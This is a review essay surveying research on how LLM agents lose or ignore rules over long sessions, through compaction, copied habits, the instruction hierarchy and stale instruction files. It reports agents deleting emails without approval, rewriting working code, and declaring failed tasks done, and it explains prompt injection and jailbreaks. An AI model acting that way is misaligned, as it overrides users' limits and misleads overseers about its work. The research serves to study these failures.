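Multi-IF, another 2024 benchmark, extended IFEval prompts to three turns and added a rule at the second and third. According to Kutomanov's review, all 14 models did worse with each turn, and o1-preview's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. Models increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier. But the number of rules also grew with each turn, so the decline can't be attributed to the longer conversation alone.

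*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns. Between questions, the models received up to six rules to follow for the rest of the conversation, such as starting every sentence with a given letter, and a program checked each rule. Average adherence fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. When the researchers repeated the test with all the rules listed again at the end of the input, adherence rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

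Both versions had the same questions and rules, but one repeated the rules as a reminder. Repeating the rules would not have helped a model that was unable to satisfy them, so the improvement shows how many failures came from not using rules that the model could follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adherence rose from 77.1% to 97.4%, which means the reminder removed almost nine tenths of its violations. Gemini 1.5 Pro's adherence rose from 47.3% to 73.9%, which removed about half. Its remaining violations may come from difficulty in meeting several rules at once.

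A model can recall a rule and still not apply it, so Epstein and colleagues may be too narrow in describing the problem as one of retrieving the rules from the conversation. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o repeated earlier instructions word for word 61% of the time when asked, and most of its other answers were close. Yet models that could recite their instructions often failed to follow them.

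### Fifty turns under the same rule

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of long conversations. They collected 1,446 rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed the ones models tend to follow without being told. They then ran 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models. A judge model checked every reply and counted a turn as a success only if the reply followed every rule then in force.

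| Rules | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, given together at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The abstract gives the fall for a single rule as more than 11%, which is much closer to the best model's result than to the average. Part of the fall behind the 63% figure comes from extra rules, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. A fairer comparison uses conversations with three rules in force at the same turn. In that comparison, models did worse if they had received the rules one at a time than if they had received all three at the start. The harness normally delivers a whole instruction file at once, so this result applies more directly to rules that a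 user adds in chat.

In another version, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't make a model generally bad at following rules. But after each replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first turn. Canaverde and colleagues don't establish why. The model may be copying earlier replies, which by then follow several different rules.

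When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the harness dropped the oldest turns, so in the conversations without replacements, some models may no longer have received a rule from turn 1. Replacing the rule every five or ten turns helps with this weakness because the current rule was always recent, and accuracy still fell between replacements. The experiment didn't test whether restating the same rule would also have restored adherence. Most of the models were also open-weight ones from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment tested them in chat, without tools.

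### Conversations without a steady decline

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, found no such decline when it tested 14 models on conversations of up to ten turns. On tasks with one to three format rules, conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The number of rules mattered much more. Most models passed about a third as many tasks with three rules as with one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule in 48.4% of tasks.

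Differences in conversation length may explain part of the disagreement, since a slow decline over 50 turns might not show between the fourth and the tenth. How Xu and colleagues built their tasks may also have hidden an effect of length. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could produce a fully correct final reply within eight attempts, which would tend to remove conversations whose length had made the rules hard to follow. One of these strong models also wrote all the earlier replies, so the tested model, which wrote only the last one, had no earlier lapses of its own to influence it.

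Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token, q, differed from those of GPT-4.1, p, which had the same conversation and the original goal:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over all possible tokens y, and D is zero if the two models agree completely. Over eight to ten turns, D fluctuated around a fairly stable level for each of three models. Reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered that level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

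This is evidence against a runaway decline, but it is weak evidence about adherence, because a model that differs from GPT-4.1 can still follow a rule, and one that differs by a constant amount can keep breaking it. Dongre and colleagues also argue that something pulls the models back, because high values of D tended to be followed by decreases, but random fluctuation around a fixed average would produce the same pattern.

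Results from sessions with real agents are also mixed. McMillan's marker became rarer on some programming tasks but not on others. Whether a rule weakens seems to depend on what the session contains, so the number of turns is a poor guide to when the agent needs a reminder.

### What happens during compaction

In the cases covered so far, the rule has mostly stayed in the model's input. Compaction can remove it. The process varies between harnesses but usually has four steps.

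1. The context window gets close to full. Harnesses typically start compaction at around 90% to 95% of the limit, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In Claude Code, users can set a lower threshold or start compaction themselves. OpenClaw can first run a silent turn in which the agent saves lasting notes to disk.

2. The harness asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the session. In Claude Code, the summary covers the user's requests, important technical ideas and pieces of code, errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks and the current work. Users who start compaction themselves can add an instruction about what to keep.

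3. The summary replaces the conversation. Anything it omits no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, unless the harness or the agent loads it again from somewhere else.

4. The harness reloads some files. Claude Code rereads up to five files that the agent has used, starting with the most recently modified. If one is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its location.

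What happens to a rule therefore depends on where it was. The table is based on Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, except for the last row, which follows from step 3.

| Where the rule is | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder, or MEMORY.md | The harness reloads the file from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to particular files | Missing until the agent reads a matching file again |
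| A skill (a set of instructions for one kind of task) that the agent has used | The harness reloads up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total, and drops the oldest skills first |
| A chat message | Survives only if the summary includes it |

When the harness shortens a skill, it keeps the beginning, so a rule at the end of a long skill can disappear. But compaction might help the agent follow a rule in the top-level CLAUDE.md, because it removes much of the text between the rule and the next action.

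### Rules lost in summaries

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation Yue described. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". When the text passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue".

The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the rule requiring approval in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the rule was missing. The difference is large, although the 100 sessions are not independent trials because they combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the user's message.

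In one session, the summary also turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. A summary can therefore misstate the agent's task as well as omit a limit on how to do it. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, and misstated tasks may be why it didn't prevent them all. The experiment makes Yue's explanation more plausible, though it can't show what happened in her inbox.

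In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long conversations and found that the compaction methods they tried kept 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the best case and 6.7% in the worst. Rules survived much more often in shorter texts, with about 90% kept in one set of 10,000-token conversations. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, raising the share that gpt-oss-120b kept from 9% to 22% with one summarising prompt.

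The researchers had assembled many of these conversations from separate chats, so a summary might omit a rule because it has little to do with the text around it. But they also tested 126 rules that were already present in real programming problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real sessions. Across 44 Claude Code sessions, 81% of the users' requirements survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. In Wang and colleagues' test, rules about how to work were the least likely to survive. Procedural updates consist largely of such rules. An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but a rule about how to work may exist only in the chat.

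How many rules a summary keeps also depends on the model that writes it. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules were in the first message, and the summarising prompt explicitly asked for lasting constraints to be included. Claude Opus 4.6 still left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

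Across all models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that drops out has little chance of returning. The mix of models may also explain part of the rise, because models that compacted most often contribute more of the later summaries.

Losing a rule doesn't always change what the agent does. In these experiments, cheating began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have started it. Cheating may even cause the loss, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to mention it in a summary. Task results also changed little for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when compaction happened more often.

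One remedy is to store rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any lasting rules into a list and attach the list to each summary. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. In a test, a second model had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. The share of correct choices rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

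## Why earlier behaviour can outweigh a new instruction

An agent may keep following an older habit even after a new rule has reached the model and survived compaction. Some habits are defaults from training, which are the ways the model acts when its input doesn't direct it otherwise. Others come from the record of the agent's past actions, which the harness keeps in the context window or in memory files. That record works much like a set of worked examples, and language models are very good at continuing a pattern of examples.

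### Defaults learned in training

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave agents short tasks on a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. Some tasks required a number whose meaning the agents could not look up, so they assumed the more usual convention. Every run succeeded when the service counted January as month 1, but only 40% did when it counted January as month 0. Every run also succeeded when event lengths were in minutes, but only 17% did when they were in seconds.

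A written rule doesn't always override a default of this kind. In other runs, the request stated that the service numbered the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Inkling, one of the six models, still failed ten attempts in a row in 27 of the 48 runs where it had to use this numbering. Xu and colleagues don't report what Inkling entered in those runs, but the likely cause is a default that starts the week on Sunday. Agents without instructions on numbering succeeded 86% of the time when 0 meant Sunday, compared with 43% when it meant Monday.

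### Copying the record

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones for each new task. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored solution, whether or not that solution was right. An agent that answered questions about medical records got 16.9% right with a fixed set of 100 worked examples. Its accuracy fell to 13.0% when it also stored everything it did, and rose to 38.9% when it stored only its correct solutions. A driving agent showed a similar drop from storing everything, but a third agent, which classified network attacks, hardly changed. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model.

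Agents also copy their own earlier replies within a session. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model writing a reply pays unusually strong attention to the words at the same position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to earlier replies rose and attention to the system prompt fell. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points on eight tasks with its full history, and 68.9 when the harness regularly cut the history back to the latest exchange. Replacing the deleted turns with a summary gave 68.8, so the benefit seems to come mostly from removing the old replies.

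These scores measure success at tasks such as mazes and web shopping, and all the models were small or old. The history can also contain information the agent needs. GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on two of the eight tasks.

### Tools that change without notice

The main experiment in *Experience Rot* measured how much an agent's performance suffers when it copies an outdated habit. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar called the participants field "attendees", and the other called it "guests". The agent first completed a task on one version, with up to ten attempts. It then received a similar task in the same conversation, either on the same version (valid experience) or on the other one (outdated experience). A third group had no earlier task.

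No error message revealed the change. If an agent wrote "attendees" where the service now expected "guests", the service accepted the request and stored an event without participants. The agent could look up the current documentation with one search or read back the stored event. A program then compared the stored result with the request. The table shows the success rates across all six models.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
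|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation alone gives the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The tool's own description also lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation gives a number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The first row shows why agents keep records. When the documentation was incomplete, valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%. With outdated experience, success was only 23%, lower than the 63% the agents achieved with no experience.

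In the third row, the model had the new field name in its input and still failed about half the time. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that a field was no longer in the tool's description but kept using it, with the comment "The tool accepted duration_minutes before." Agents with experience rarely searched the documentation before writing; they did so in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done.

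Nobody had told these agents to check anything, so none of this is disobedience. Reusing a call that just worked is usually sensible, and it produced the 100% in the column for valid experience.

### An instruction that agents followed only once

Xu and colleagues then tested whether an instruction could break the habit. They added a sentence to the system prompt ordering the agent to check the documentation for the exact fields and values "before your first tool call that changes data in a request". In another condition, they added almost the same sentence to the final request. The table shows these and other additions, all tested with complete documentation and outdated experience.

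| Addition | Searched the documentation before writing | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 46% | 4.0 |
| Instruction to check the documentation, in the system prompt | 4% | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction, in the final request | 100% | 99% | 3.7 |
| Version number and notice that the service has changed | 7% | 50% | 3.9 |
| Text of the documentation, in the system prompt | 7% | 54% | 3.5 |
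| Text of the documentation, in the final request | 9% | 99% | 2.9 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 3% | 91% | 6.5 |

The system-prompt instruction made matters worse. Agents did as instructed in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones, no higher than the rate without the instruction. Following it earlier had put the old documentation into the conversation, and their first attempt at the final task used the old form in 96% of runs, compared with 80% without the instruction. GLM-5.3-Flash gave a possible reason in another run, where it skipped a search because "I already know the format from the previous search".

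Position may not fully explain the jump from 29% to 99%. The instruction in the final request was closer to the action, but it was also new, and the agent had not yet complied with it. The system prompt also referred to "a request" and the final message to "this request", so an agent might have assumed that one search was enough for both tasks. Xu and colleagues had the system-prompt instruction in place before the habit formed, so their comparison shows how a standing rule can lapse after one use, but doesn't test a rule added to the system prompt later.

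The last row of the table also suggests that position isn't the only thing that affects whether agents follow an instruction. The instruction to read back the result was in the system prompt too, yet agents followed it in 92% of the final tasks. The difference may come from agents copying their own earlier behaviour. An agent that reads back its result in the first task leaves an example in the record, and that example still fits the next task.

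Another test supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. When this history showed the agent reading back its result, agents read back their own result 84% of the time and succeeded in 88% of runs. When the researchers removed that step from the history, the figures were 17% and 58%. An agent's history can therefore reinforce a rule if the actions in it follow that rule.

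Pointing agents to the documentation can help only if it contains the answer. When it didn't, the instruction in the final request still made every agent search, but the success rate was only 25%. Reading back the result raised the success rate to 69% but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience.

### Experience in memory files

Starting a new session removes the conversation but not the notes an agent has saved. In another test, Xu and colleagues designed final tasks that depended on the earlier task, such as inviting "my review panel" again. They stored the experience from the earlier task in four ways.

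| Where the experience was | Success when valid | Success when outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file written by the agent | 99% | 72% |
| Entries retrieved from that file | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Notes did less harm than the full conversation, and agents that had only notes searched the documentation more often. But 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, which carried the habit into new sessions. Labelling the file with the service's version reduced the loss from 27 percentage points to 20, and placing the current documentation beside the file reduced it to 10.

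The loss also grew with the number of earlier tasks. In a single conversation, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

A correction in memory helps only if the agent retrieves it and recognises that the old entry is out of date. According to *StaleBench* (2026), an ordinary similarity search returned the old version of a fact 53% of the time when the memory store held both an old and a new version. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a remembered fact about a user is out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 55.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 15.7%.

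An outdated procedure doesn't always cause errors. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model, qwen3:8b, a stored procedure for finding the cheapest item in each category and adding up the prices, then tested it on tasks that the procedure no longer fitted. In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers together cost $8, but a discount on another pair brought its price down to $7. The model chose the discounted pair whether or not it had the stored procedure. Across 32 runs with four kinds of mismatch, it made none of the errors that Cao had defined in advance as signs of following the old procedure.

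This is weak evidence that stale procedures are safe. Only 24 of the runs could have shown such an error, and six of those had no stored procedure. If the other 18 were independent trials, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors even with a true error rate of 15%. In an earlier pilot, two versions of the procedure led the model to a $36.80 purchase, but it found the correct $20 option without one. Follow-up tests didn't reproduce this result.

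The results are also compatible with *Experience Rot*. Cao put every price and discount rule in the new task, and agents in the other experiment nearly always succeeded when the final request included the current documentation. Cao's stored procedure was also a general description, which gives a model less to copy than a finished tool call does.

### How far the results apply to stronger models

*Experience Rot* tested six models, most of them small or cheap, on small artificial services with one simple harness. A harness that plans or checks its own work could give different results. The models also differed widely. When the agents had outdated experience and the tool's description included the new field or value, MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5% of its runs. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in all of its runs because it read back its result after every write. Xu and colleagues haven't established why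 the agents stopped checking, and they say only that copying is consistent with their data.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) included a stronger model, GPT-5.5. Agents had several groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice. Unlike in *Experience Rot*, a failed call returned a failure message. Ye calculated the share of each agent's tool calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplied these shares together to get the agent's score. In another condition, Ye prompted the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure.

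| Model | Score without the prompt | Score with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The prompt helped the two stronger models a lot and the two weaker ones hardly at all. But GPT-5.5's low initial score came mainly from calling several groups at once, usually including the right one, so its improvement isn't good evidence of breaking a fixed habit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a better example. In turns after the working group changed to one that had never worked before, it left out the new group 36% of the time without the prompt and never with it.

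### Drift inherited from another agent

The record doesn't have to be the agent's own. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to invest in low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini gradually moved away from the profit goal under this pressure, but the newer models kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps.

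The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure from the start, now drifted too. Models that reason before answering resisted better. Across the stock-trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. Agents often invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. When the system prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini's drift largely disappeared, but most other models improved little or not at all. Inherited drift was weaker in a second setting, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency-room queue.

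One of these experiments comes close to testing a procedural update mid-session. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. The record of its earlier trades stayed in the context window, and stakeholder messages now favoured profit. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, the GPT models and the Gemini models switched to the new goal. So an edited system prompt can override a model's own record, but some models kept following the record even when the edit reversed their main goal.

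### Interference from superseded values

Old information can also interfere when the model only has to recall the latest version. In the value-tracking experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and Sun (*Unable to Forget*, 2025) found that accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates. Each of the first few outdated values therefore lowered accuracy more than each later one did. Many of the errors were earlier values of the same item.

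With 100 updates per item, telling the models to forget all previous updates hardly helped, changing accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Errors then clustered around the values given just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented answer, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The prompt still contained the old values, but they now appeared to belong to a finished task.

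*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) repeated the basic test with 39 models and up to 300 values per item. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. In 56% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value of the right item, and in most of the others it gave no value. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170.3 on a combined score with a maximum of about 188, compared with 99.2 for GPT-5 and 22.0 for o1, so severe interference isn't inevitable even with this kind of input.

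Few people revise a rule 300 times, however, and two or three versions of a rule in the prompt would probably cause little interference of this kind. But an agent that has handled hundreds of similar emails in one session has a much longer record of working the old way.

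## What happens when the new rule conflicts with other text

The context window often contains text that conflicts with a new rule. A customer may ask an agent to skip a check that its rules require, a web page may contain its own instructions, and an instruction file may still contain the old version of the rule. Developers train models to resolve such conflicts according to the source of each instruction.

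### The ranking that developers train into models

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox. They argued that models often gave such text the same weight as the developer's instructions. They ranked system messages first, then the user's messages, then the model's earlier output, and finally whatever tools return, including web pages and files.

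They taught this order to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of generated examples. When the instructions were compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training) improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. As a side effect, the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

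OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks its own basic rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages. A company's standing instructions for its agent usually count as developer messages. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. When two messages of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier.

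The rank of an instruction file depends on the harness. OpenClaw adds the user's files to the system prompt. Claude Code and Codex put them in a user message, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). A rule in CLAUDE.md therefore has roughly the same formal rank as a request the user types later.

Training only makes a model more likely to follow the higher-ranked text, whereas an operating system, to which Wallace and colleagues compared the ranking, blocks a program that lacks permission. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, describe this precedence as "not directly programmed but learned". Further training can make a model follow the ranking more often, but not always. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), extra training on conflicts raised GPT-5 mini's score from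 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%.

Models also differ in how they have learned to treat the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some gave a rule more weight when it was in the system prompt, some gave it less, and for others the location made no difference.

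### Early tests of the ranking

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) put one rule in the system prompt and a conflicting rule in the user's message, such as one asking for at least 10 sentences and the other for fewer than 5. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of rules, and tested each pair twice, swapping which rule was in the system prompt. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

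When a rule stood alone, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt's rule conflicted with another, they followed only the system prompt's rule in 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised GPT-4o's rate from 47% to 64% on simple prompts, but only from 36% to 41% on longer, more realistic ones. The content of a rule also mattered, as all six models were biased towards lowercase over capitals regardless of which rule had priority.

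These figures may overstate the failure, because a model might reasonably treat the system prompt's request for long posts as a default that a user can change by asking for a short one. Emphatic wording removes most of this doubt, but even with it GPT-4o followed the system rule in less than two thirds of its responses.

Mu and colleagues used more realistic rules, adapting 14 system prompts from public chatbots and writing 239 user messages that either fitted the rules or conflicted with them. In another 504 tests, they filled the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o at keeping to its system prompt among these distractions, but its advantage was smaller when instructions conflicted. Finding a rule and giving it priority therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. Fine-tuning on similar data also helped Llama 3.1 8B,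 a small model, so much that it did better than GPT-4o mini on all the researchers' tests of system-prompt adherence.

### Results for newer models

The best recent models follow the ranking far more often. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs each. In some conflicts, the user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, text returned by a tool contained an instruction that interfered with the user's request. The table shows how often the models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

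| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Compliance still depended on the kind of rule and how it was worded. On average, models obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. In a matched set of tests, models followed a rule stated plainly in the system prompt 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it.

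A system prompt differs from a user's message in position, message type and often label, and most tests change all three together. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the three by moving identical sentences around the input. They ran 1,080 scenarios on 14 open-weight models, testing most with reasoning both on and off, and excluded replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

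When a rule in the opening system message conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 models followed the rule in 6% to 17% of replies, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to give the system message priority, followed it in 63% and 76%. The smaller of the two often took no action at all, and counting those replies lowers its figure from 63% to 35%.

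When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model tested followed the rule less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause is unclear because these models' chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message. The experiment included no Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't show that developers in general should move their rules to a user message.

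### Agents that followed an outdated file

An instruction file can also conflict with the project it describes. A stale rule is one that stays in the prompt after the facts or wishes behind it have changed. Xu and Wu found one in OpenAI's Codex project, where for 24 days an instruction file had a rule that agents should update a document that no longer existed.

To see what agents do with stale rules, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file asked for another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used `logging`, Python's standard tool for recording events. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, some projects reversed what the code used and what the file required, so a general preference for `logging` could not decide the result. The agents had to add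 a feature that required four or five choices between the two sets of conventions.

Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI on GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

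| Result | Claude Code, without sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, without sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

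Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and still followed the file. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. With the sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code.

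This is strong evidence that prompt edits can have a large effect. One added sentence changed the share of choices that followed the code by 87 percentage points in two widely used agents. The outdated lines did damage because they had an equally strong effect. The agents also did not copy the other convention, even though they had read plenty of existing code that followed it.

McMillan's marker rule, by contrast, reached only about 68%. One likely reason is that the marker was an extra step the agent could leave out, whereas an agent reporting its status has to choose between `print` and `logging` anyway.

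Xu and Wu attribute the result to the trained ranking, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because they never varied how the code reached the model. The agents may also have read the file as a statement of what the team wanted, which would often be correct. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. Such rules describe a goal, and the code needs to change to meet it.

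An agent that finds `print` in the file and `logging` in the code can't tell from these alone which is out of date, so the extra sentence could also block a genuine update. If a team adds a rule to its instruction file to switch to `logging`, the rule conflicts with all the existing code, and under the extra sentence the agent should follow the code. Xu and Wu's projects could not reveal this problem because the file was the outdated source in all 40. Rules about how to work, such as running the tests before saving a change, shouldn't be affected.

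Outright errors in instruction files are less common than this experiment might suggest. Ghimire and Damian also checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,227 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, or about one error for every three or four projects. When a file or folder moved, developers eventually fixed 61% of the stale mentions, mostly in the same commit as the move.

### The cost of an outdated command

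A wrong path does less obvious damage than a wrong convention, because the agent gets an error or an empty result and can look elsewhere. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured this damage using three stale lines from real projects. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix 22 bugs. In each of the 732 runs, the line was stale, corrected or absent. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

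| What the line gave | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line mainly when the task led them to it. Every fix in the first project needed testing, so nearly every run used the test command. In the third project, none of the bugs required the file named in the stale line. Removing the procedure didn't fully solve the problem, because some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

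The agents fixed the bug in almost every run, so measuring success alone would have missed the effect. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no other case showed a clear difference. Removing the command did not reduce Sonnet's tool calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

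More seriously, Claude Code didn't flag an error when the stale command failed. The command ran no tests because the old test folder no longer existed, but the agents had passed its output through another program to shorten it, and that program finished normally. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

The stale line then remained for the next session. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, although nobody had asked them to. Agents mentioned the mismatch in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an old path. Claude Code had reported conflicts far more often in Xu and Wu's experiment, where it didn't have to find a way around an error.

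### Old and new versions in the same prompt

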